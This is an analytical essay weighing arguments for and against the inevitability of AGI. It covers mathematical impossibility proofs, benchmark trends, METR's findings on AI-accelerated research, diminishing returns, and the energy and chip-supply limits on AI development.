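A logistic curve is a standard model of growth that approaches a ceiling. If a quantity starts at 1, grows at rate r and has a ceiling of K, its size after t steps is:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

Two hypothetical lines of research have the same growth rate of 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 80 and the other a ceiling of 120. Human level is 100.

| Step | Ceiling of 80 | Ceiling of 120 |
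|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| 13 | 71.5 | 101.8 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 119.4 |

After four steps, both columns have grown about sevenfold and differ by less than 3%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Each generation improves on the last in both columns, but the first never reaches human level, while the second passes it at the thirteenth step. Extrapolating from the first four steps to either outcome is therefore a guess.

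In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the assumption that early successes lie on a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. Dreyfus quotes his brother Stuart, who compared it to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming to be on its way to the moon. His main example was the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s, in which programs that worked in tiny artificial worlds failed to scale up because they lacked the common sense that people use without noticing.

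Dreyfus was right about the logic and about those programs. It is less clear whether today's systems are in the same position, because their common sense has improved. Alexander recalls that GPT-3 failed when the psychologist Gary Marcus asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could answer. This improvement is a reason to take more seriously the claim that continued progress will reach human level, though it might still fall short.

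A sceptic has to identify a limit on progress to show that research will fall short of human level. Two groups of researchers have tried to find such a limit with mathematics.

### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that nobody can create a human-like system by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

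They imagine an engineer working under very generous conditions. She can sample situations paired with the ways people behave in them, and the data contain no errors. From these samples she has to produce a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a human noticeably more often than chance would. Her method counts as feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the situations.

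The proof connects her task to a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones, each labeled zero or one. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to say which. Computer scientists already knew this puzzle is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Almost all of them believe no such method exists.

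Now suppose the engineer does have a fast method, and apply it to the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
2. Run her method on samples from the puzzle, and collect the program it produces.
3. Test that program on fresh samples.
4. If it beats chance, a perfect short program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.

Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly. Since that is almost certainly impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

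Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, in effect objects to the first step. The strings and labels in the puzzle can follow any pattern, including one constructed to be as hard as possible, but human behaviour follows particular patterns, and the proof gives no reason to think they are that hard. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would need to account for the built-in biases that make some patterns easier than others for each learning system to learn.

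The objection looks decisive to me as far as the proof goes, because the same reasoning fails on an easier task. If we replace human behaviour with photographs that people have labelled as containing a cat or not, it would "prove" that nobody can train a computer to recognise cats noticeably better than chance, which computers have done for years.

Human behaviour may be so much more open-ended than cat photographs that no built-in bias would help enough, but a defender would need evidence for this that the theorem doesn't supply. Children learn to behave like humans from limited experience, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases.

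### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible by any method. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system, that mathematics can only partially model such systems, and that a computer can do only what someone has a model for. They don't claim that minds are immaterial.

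Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one instance of it for a very long time gives the same average as watching many instances at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Her wealth therefore almost certainly shrinks toward zero, even though the average keeps growing.

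Machine learning has a related difficulty. Developers adjust a model to make few errors on a sample of data, but in theory it can be relied on to make few errors on later data only if those data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this requirement, because people and their surroundings keep changing in new ways. If they are right, no sample would be adequate, however large.

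That shows that nobody can guarantee good performance in changed conditions, but performance may still be good. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. So at least one physical system can do this, and evolution, which Chalmers noted has no foresight, produced that system without a mathematical model. A machine might not need a sample of every future situation either, if it could work out what to do when the situation arose.

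One theoretical objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument rests on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. They reply that the theorem doesn't show how to find the right network from limited data, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps shifting. They are right that the theorem alone doesn't show that AGI can be built.

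The other objection appeals to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including the brain if it is such a system. Landgrebe and Smith call the principle a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure, and that it would reproduce only one brain's path through an unpredictable world. The difficulty of measurement is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of a brain. But an engineer can simulate a pump without tracking every water molecule, and nobody has shown that thought depends on the brain's details at that scale. A simulation that reproduced only one brain's path would also still reach human level if that brain belonged to a capable human.

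Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of AI systems' rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities, are unreliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers were in their training data. When SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with unpublished code, came out, leading models scored roughly 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also harder, and that faulty tests don't prove their thesis, because an unreliable score doesn't show that a system lacks the ability being tested.

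Landgrebe and Smith made a more testable claim in an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that AGI requires the ability to converse on open-ended topics, and that no machine could master this. They thought nobody could collect enough data, because human dialogue is as varied as human culture, and they noted that systems such as Siri and Alexa came nowhere close. Chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could insist that chatbots still haven't mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but their argument from insufficient data implied that even far less capable chatbots were impossible.

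### What the tests measure

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) predict that machines will fail tests whose material stays secret during training and changes continually. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes fairly close to such a test. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, all of which people can solve. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported a best score of about 0.5% for leading models in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

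The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a second score for Astra from the same day, 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. But the 37-point gap suggests that when a system's progress levels off, the cause may be the software around the model rather than a limit of the model itself.

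Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the designers of secret games still have habits, and that companies can train on similar games. That is a fair point about ARC-AGI-3, but it would apply to any test that people write.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but corrections can't account for most of a rise that large. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's chatbot, as Common Dreams'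 *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Nobody had verified the proof at the time.

A test can measure little further progress once a system gets nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. On this index, the leading model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

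So the curve hasn't begun to flatten, but we can't infer from this how high its ceiling is. Growth on a logistic curve is fastest halfway to the ceiling. If growth is still speeding up, the ceiling would be more than twice the present level, but only on a scale with a natural zero. The index has none, so "twice 167" is meaningless. No score on the index corresponds to human level either. The index is good evidence that AI is improving, which few people now dispute, but weaker evidence about where the improvement leads.

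### AI's part in AI research

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, they might overcome obstacles that would stop human researchers. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether this was happening at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

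METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Most of that assistance still goes to human researchers who remain in charge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings, and summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

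Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The size of the acceleration also depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the tasks are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

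AI's share of the credit is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to run experiments, quite apart from the compute that trains the final model. If AI made them more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more. Counting this reduces AI's direct share to less than half, by his estimate. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

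software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the labour without adding compute speeds up progress by only 46%. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Even if the whole company's labour had grown twelvefold, progress would be less than four times as fast under the formula.

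In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reads METR's findings as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be developing their own successors without human help (full recursive self-improvement) in less than a year. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, though Infobae notes that METR isn't confident about this and changed its mind several times during the study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

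All of this bears more on when AGI might arrive than on whether it will. In the example with two curves, doubling the growth rate would bring the first line of research to its ceiling of 80 in half the time, but progress would still stop there. Faster research would get past that ceiling only if it also found new methods with higher ones. AI researchers may well find such methods, as human researchers have, but we can't tell whether they will from a rising score on well-defined tasks.

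### Diminishing returns

Each step forward also seems to require more resources than the last. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that OpenAI's models have shown no clear improvement on the company's own real research tasks, even as their benchmark scores climbed.

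Progress in other fields also came to require more research effort, long before AI could help. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept hiring more researchers. This is encouraging for people who expect AGI, provided that someone keeps funding the growing effort or AI systems supply it.

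But diminishing returns don't necessarily imply a ceiling. Suppose human level is 100 points away. In one line of research, the first generation gains 10 points and each later generation gains nine-tenths as much as the one before it, so the next gains are 9 and 8.1. In a second line, each generation gains 10 points divided by its number, so the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. After ten generations, the first line has gained 65 points and the second only 29. Yet the first line will never reach 100, because its gains add up to 100 only in the limit, while the second will reach it after 12,367 generations.

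Harris would be right about the second line of research, where any progress would be enough to reach human level given enough time. But nobody who calls AGI inevitable expects it to take twelve thousand generations of models. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore seriously weakens claims that AGI will arrive by a particular date, but does much less to weaken the claim that it will arrive eventually.

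### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think the argument about ceilings is out of date because AI has already reached human level. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time would one day count as the first examples of AGI, much as the ENIAC of 1945, though slow and unreliable, now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. More recently, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk says that Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist.

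On this view, a system is an AGI if it can attempt almost any intellectual task and does many of them well, even if it has strange weaknesses. People who accept this definition can't also use the term for a future event that will transform everything, because by their account AGI is already here and most people still go to work. Kaplan seems comfortable with that. He rates the risk that AI will wipe out humanity as equal to the risk that aliens might land tomorrow.

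Others want a system that people could rely on to do a capable person's work. In September 2026, Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI either, although Astra scored 99.9% on the foundation's own test. Sceptics have to say in advance what would change their minds. They have said that AI couldn't manage simple arithmetic, common sense or unfamiliar puzzles, and some systems later managed each of these. If sceptics start to require that AI do everything at least as well as people do, they are asking for something closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

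If AGI means matching capable humans across most cognitive tasks, whether it has arrived depends largely on what counts as a task. Astra solves mathematics problems that nearly everyone would fail, so counting exam questions would support the view that AGI has arrived, but counting whole jobs would not, at least while AI systems still depend on people for the most important steps in building their successors.

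Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams. In the same post he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. These views are consistent because he thinks superintelligence will arrive if companies stay on their present path, and he is asking them to take a different one.

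## Energy as a limit

Some people expect a lack of energy to stop AI before it becomes AGI, even if research could otherwise reach human level. AI developers use more electricity every year, and that growth can't go on forever on a finite planet.

A shortage of energy refutes the claim that AGI is inevitable only if it is a binding constraint, meaning that it would stop AI below the level AGI needs, and only if nobody could get round it. Showing that a limit exists is therefore not enough, because AI could reach AGI before hitting the limit, and people might find a way round a limit that would stop it sooner.

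A sceptic therefore has to estimate both how much energy AGI would need and how much people could supply. The supply is easy to look up. Nobody knows how much AGI would need, but the brain and the laws of physics give some idea of how low that amount could be.

### The brain and Landauer's limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't have to use much energy. The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A brain needs about as much energy for its first thirty years as that household uses in six months.

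Physics allows computers to use far less energy than they do now. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Resetting a bit to 0 reduces its possible values from two to one. This lowers the memory's disorder, so the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to gain at least as much disorder, which they do by absorbing heat. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum heat released is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

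Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, draws about 1 kilowatt and performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits, because most logic gates discard their inputs. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a figure chosen for illustration, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum.

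Moving data accounts for much of the difference. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that one 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (1 femtojoule = 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it, so designers try to use each number many times after fetching it.

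Even Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer could avoid the limit by using reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Such a machine would also need circuits that waste very little energy as they switch.

### How far chips are behind the brain

Estimates of the brain's efficiency differ enormously because nobody agrees on what counts as an operation. *More than MACs* (2025) counts each signal that passes through a synapse (a connection between neurons). It multiplies an average firing rate of 0.7 signals a second by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, then divides by 20 watts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a much higher range, and *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) goes higher still by assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second on 25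 watts.

| Source | Brain operations per joule | Brain's advantage over a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| *More than MACs* | 3.5–35 trillion | 1.6–16 times |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 50–5,000 trillion | 22–2,200 times |
| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 40,000 trillion | 18,000 times |

Even the highest of these estimates is compatible with Landauer's limit. At 1,000 erased bits per operation, 10¹⁸ operations a second would need at least 3 watts, well below what the brain uses. So this limit wouldn't prevent AI from reaching human level.

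Today's chips could supply that much calculation too, but it would take about 440 B200s running at full speed. Chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the whole installation would draw about 1.1 megawatts. The largest AI data centre could run roughly a thousand such installations at once. The hard part is that nobody knows how to write or train a program that uses those operations as well as a brain does.

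Energy could still matter under a stricter definition of AGI, such as the one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which requires running costs below $25 an hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a system drawing 1.1 megawatts would exceed that limit, since its electricity alone would cost about $90 an hour. At the upper power estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, electricity would cost about $9 an hour.

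### Why the brain doesn't prove that engineers will succeed

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts, though people may not be able to build a machine that does the same. Birds likewise show that something that flies can also heal its wounds and reproduce, yet after more than a century of aviation no aeroplane can do either.

*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes features of the brain that are hard to copy in silicon. Neurons use energy mainly when they fire, and only a small fraction are active at any time. The brain packs its wiring into three dimensions, so signals travel very short distances, whereas chips use a lot of energy to move data. The brain also tolerates noise and imprecision, while conventional chips use energy to produce exact, repeatable results.

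The 20-watt figure also excludes the energy used by all the ancestors through which evolution developed the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. AI developers have to use energy to search for their own designs. According to Ostrovsky, the final training of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Companies also use many times as much compute for experiments and abandoned models as for final training runs.

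However, AI hardware is getting about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chips would close a 16-fold gap with the brain in about eight years and an 18,000-fold gap in about 29. The rate may not last. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* points out that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips don't always do more calculations per joule than the previous generation, because each one draws about twice the power. The paper leaves open whether engineers will reach the brain's efficiency or stall well short of it.

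Engineers may not need to match the brain's efficiency to build AGI. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds, but airlines fly them because passengers pay for the fuel. An AGI that needed a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 kilowatts, less than many electric cars use on a motorway. So although the brain's efficiency is only weak evidence that engineers will match it, their failure to do so would also be weak evidence that AGI won't come.

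### Electricity for data centres

Energy could limit AGI development if developers cannot get enough electricity while they are still looking for a way to build it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use grew 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew 3%. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The agency's November 2026 outlook projects 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

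| Year | Electricity used by data centres | Average power | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 1.7% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950–1,000 TWh | 108–114 GW | about 3% |

These totals include data centres that stream films and store email, but the IEA expects AI sites to cause about three-quarters of the growth. If the projection is right, data centres will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. That is a lot for one industry, but the world could supply much more if it had to.

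Getting the electricity to one place is harder. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at the largest AI site in November 2026, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A site that size needs new power lines and substations, and other projects are waiting for them too. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that, by the IEA's count, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for grid connections. The agency thinks annual grid spending has to rise by about half from the present $400 billion to meet demand in 2030.

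Texas shows how congested a grid can become. By August 2026 companies had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts of new demand, most of it for data centres, to a grid whose record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit and that the grid operator, ERCOT, had delayed its review of the requests. ERCOT also stopped giving data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. In September Abbott halted their environmental permits. The state was issuing permits again by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended.

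The queue overstates the shortage because many of these projects will never be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it gave only 66.4 gigawatts its highest status and left 302.2 gigawatts out of its first study. Still, 66.4 gigawatts is nearly three-quarters of the state's record peak demand.

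The pause is also partly political. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. A moratorium would be a political choice, so it is more relevant to whether anybody stops AGI than to whether the world has enough energy for it. Companies could build in another state.

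Developers have several ways to deal with a crowded grid. Ostrovsky says xAI used gas turbines on its own site to start a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, but pollution rose sharply in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed them. If American data centres could cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the existing grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare. Ostrovsky says data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

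Electricity costs little compared with the chips it powers, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay well above the normal price for power. Expensive electricity is therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded AGI project, though a shortage of grid connections could delay it by years.

### When the doubling has to stop

A trend can run into a limit surprisingly fast if it keeps doubling. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, the world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,700 gigawatts. If the power of the largest AI site doubled every year from 1.037 gigawatts, it would reach the world's whole output after n years, where:

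1.037 × 2ⁿ = 3,700, so n = log₂(3,700 / 1.037) ≈ 11.8

The record for power use at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, one site would be using all the world's present electricity by 2036. Slightly slower growth would put the date at about 2038. No site will ever use that much, because people need electricity for everything else, so the trend has to break within a dozen years.

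Growth in the power of the largest data center may already be slowing. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is about eighteen months away and a little more than twice New Carlisle's present power, so the record would double roughly every sixteen months. Epoch counts only projects already under construction, but few companies could start a larger one now and finish it by then.

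None of this shows that the trend will break below human level. The world's electricity output is about 3,600 times what New Carlisle can draw, though a single project could use only part of it. A hundred gigawatts would be about as much as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, and it is hard to imagine a government allowing one company to take much more. If that is the practical maximum, developers can still increase the power of a site about a hundredfold. At one doubling a year, they would reach that limit in under seven years.

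Training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, while the largest American power plant can produce about 7. Developers could draw on several plants by dividing the work between sites connected by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has illustrated how a 10-gigawatt training run might use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

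The AI industry has proportionally less room to grow than its largest site. AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, less than 1% of the world's average electricity output. If capacity doubled every year, it would exceed that output in seven years. Forecasters expect much slower growth. Even so, companies that want many large sites at once will compete for electricity long before any single site reaches a hundred gigawatts.

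Limited energy is a serious problem for anyone who predicts AGI by a certain date from the growth of training runs. If AGI needs ten times the power of today's largest site, developers may have that much by the early 2030s. If it needs ten thousand times as much, they can't supply it by building more sites with current technology, and will have to wait for more efficient chips or algorithms. Such a delay is consistent with the claim that AGI will come eventually, provided that the energy supply doesn't shrink in the meantime.

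### Energy descent

Some people expect energy descent, a long decline in the energy available to society as fossil fuels run down. If they are right, today's data centres belong to a brief period of unusually abundant energy, and AGI may have to be built during that period or not at all.

In a 2011 blog post, *Galactic-Scale Energy*, the astrophysicist Tom Murphy calculated how long energy use could keep growing. He assumed that it would start at 12 terawatts and grow by 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by ten each century. After about 275 years, people would need all the energy from solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all the land on Earth. After 1,350 years, they would need the entire output of the Sun. A new source such as fusion wouldn't help for long, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At this rate of growth, the waste heat alone would bring the Earth's surface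 to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years.

Murphy's arithmetic is sound, and it shows that energy use cannot grow exponentially for a thousand years. But it allows more than two centuries of growth before solar panels run out of land. By his figures, those panels would supply nearly 600 times the energy use he starts from, so sunlight could support a much larger energy supply if a civilisation managed to collect it.

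To conclude that energy will decline soon, people need a different argument, and they usually base it on the effort of getting fuel. The energy return on investment (EROI) of a fuel is the energy it delivers divided by the energy people spend to obtain it. The share left over for everything else is:

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

At an energy return on investment (EROI) of 50, society keeps 98% of the energy it extracts. At 10 it keeps 90%, at 5 it keeps 80%, and at 2 only half. Companies tend to extract the easiest oil and gas first, so EROI tends to fall as they move to deeper or poorer deposits. As it falls, the share of energy society keeps shrinks slowly at first and then quickly.

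A society can replace fossil fuels with solar panels, but building the panels takes energy before they produce any. Murphy called this the energy trap. If fuel supplies fall by 2% a year, and a replacement takes four years to produce the energy used to build it, then replacing the lost 2% takes another 8% of the year's energy. The shortage that year is 10% instead of 2%. Politicians facing elections soon might delay the replacement, which would make the shortage worse. A society short of energy would probably prioritise hospitals and farms over data centres.

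The severity of the trap depends heavily on the energy payback time. If the replacement produces as much energy as it took to build within one year, the energy required falls from 8% to 2%, and a society can escape much more easily. Starting early, while fuel is still plentiful, also helps, and many countries have done so. Hindustan Times reports that solar panels produced 2,723 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA expects 9,381 in 2035 if governments carry out the policies they have announced, and 8,347 under only the policies already in force. Even in the lower projection, the increase is more than five times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030.

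Electricity supplied only 23% of the energy that people and businesses used in 2025, and the IEA projects that its share will reach only 29% by 2035. Most of the mines, ships and factories that produce and deliver solar panels still burn fuel. Believers in energy descent can point to these facts as a fair reason to doubt that electricity will replace fuel quickly. But AI needs electricity, so data centres are among the easier things to run on solar power once batteries can supply them through the night.

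The closure of shipping routes in 2026 gave some idea of how societies respond to a fuel shortage. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, before a conflict disrupted the traffic. The IEA calls the disruption the largest energy supply shock in history. Many countries turned to energy they could produce at home, mainly solar and nuclear power. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis probably wouldn't stop the construction of AI data centres, though it could slow it. The episode is only a partial test of how societies would respond to the depletion of oil fields, because depletion, unlike the closure of a strait, can't be reversed.

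The slow pace of energy descent also makes it less likely to prevent AGI. A decline of 2% a year would leave the world with two-thirds of its present energy after twenty years. If researchers build AGI by the 2040s, most of the decline will come too late to stop them. After a hundred years, about 13% of the present energy supply would remain. If electricity fell by the same proportion, New Carlisle's hardware would still need only about 0.2% of the remaining supply. People in a much poorer world could power one large project if they could still make the chips and thought the project worth the sacrifice.

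However, the timing reply depends on AGI arriving fairly soon, and it becomes weaker the longer AGI takes. A slow decline could also gradually reduce the yearly chance of AGI, as researchers lost funding and companies closed their laboratories. If that chance fell by 5% of its value each year, as in an earlier illustration, AGI might never arrive, even if electricity remained available.

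## Chips, minerals, data and money as limits

AI developers need advanced chips as well as electricity, and these chips are among the hardest things in the world to make. They depend on machines from one Dutch company, factories in Taiwan, memory plants in South Korea, and minerals that come largely from a few countries. Developers also need training data and enough money to pay for everything.

Chips, minerals, data or money could run short in three ways, two of which could prevent AGI rather than only delay it. In a shortage, producers can't keep up with buyers, so prices rise and projects wait. By itself this can only postpone AGI, because a shortage ends when producers catch up or buyers lose interest. In a depletion, people use up something that can't be replenished, which could prevent AGI if nobody found a substitute. A chokepoint is a place in the supply chain where one war, embargo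 or accident could halt most of the supply. Such a halt could postpone AGI or prevent it, depending on whether anyone rebuilds afterwards.

### Lithography machines and chip factories

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Most cost about $200 million. In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". By October he had acknowledged that it would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

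Buyers wait more than a year for one of ASML's chipmaking machines. The company aims to ship about 85 of its standard EUV machines in 2027 and had planned to ship 110 in 2028, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). It may now add a dozen to the 2028 total, but the first part of its new campus won't be ready until 2029.

ASML's output is growing by about 30% a year, which doubles it in 2.6 years. Each machine prints chips for many years, so the number in use keeps rising even while customers complain of a shortage. Chip production can therefore keep growing, but the shortage makes it hard for production to grow as fast as AI companies' spending has.

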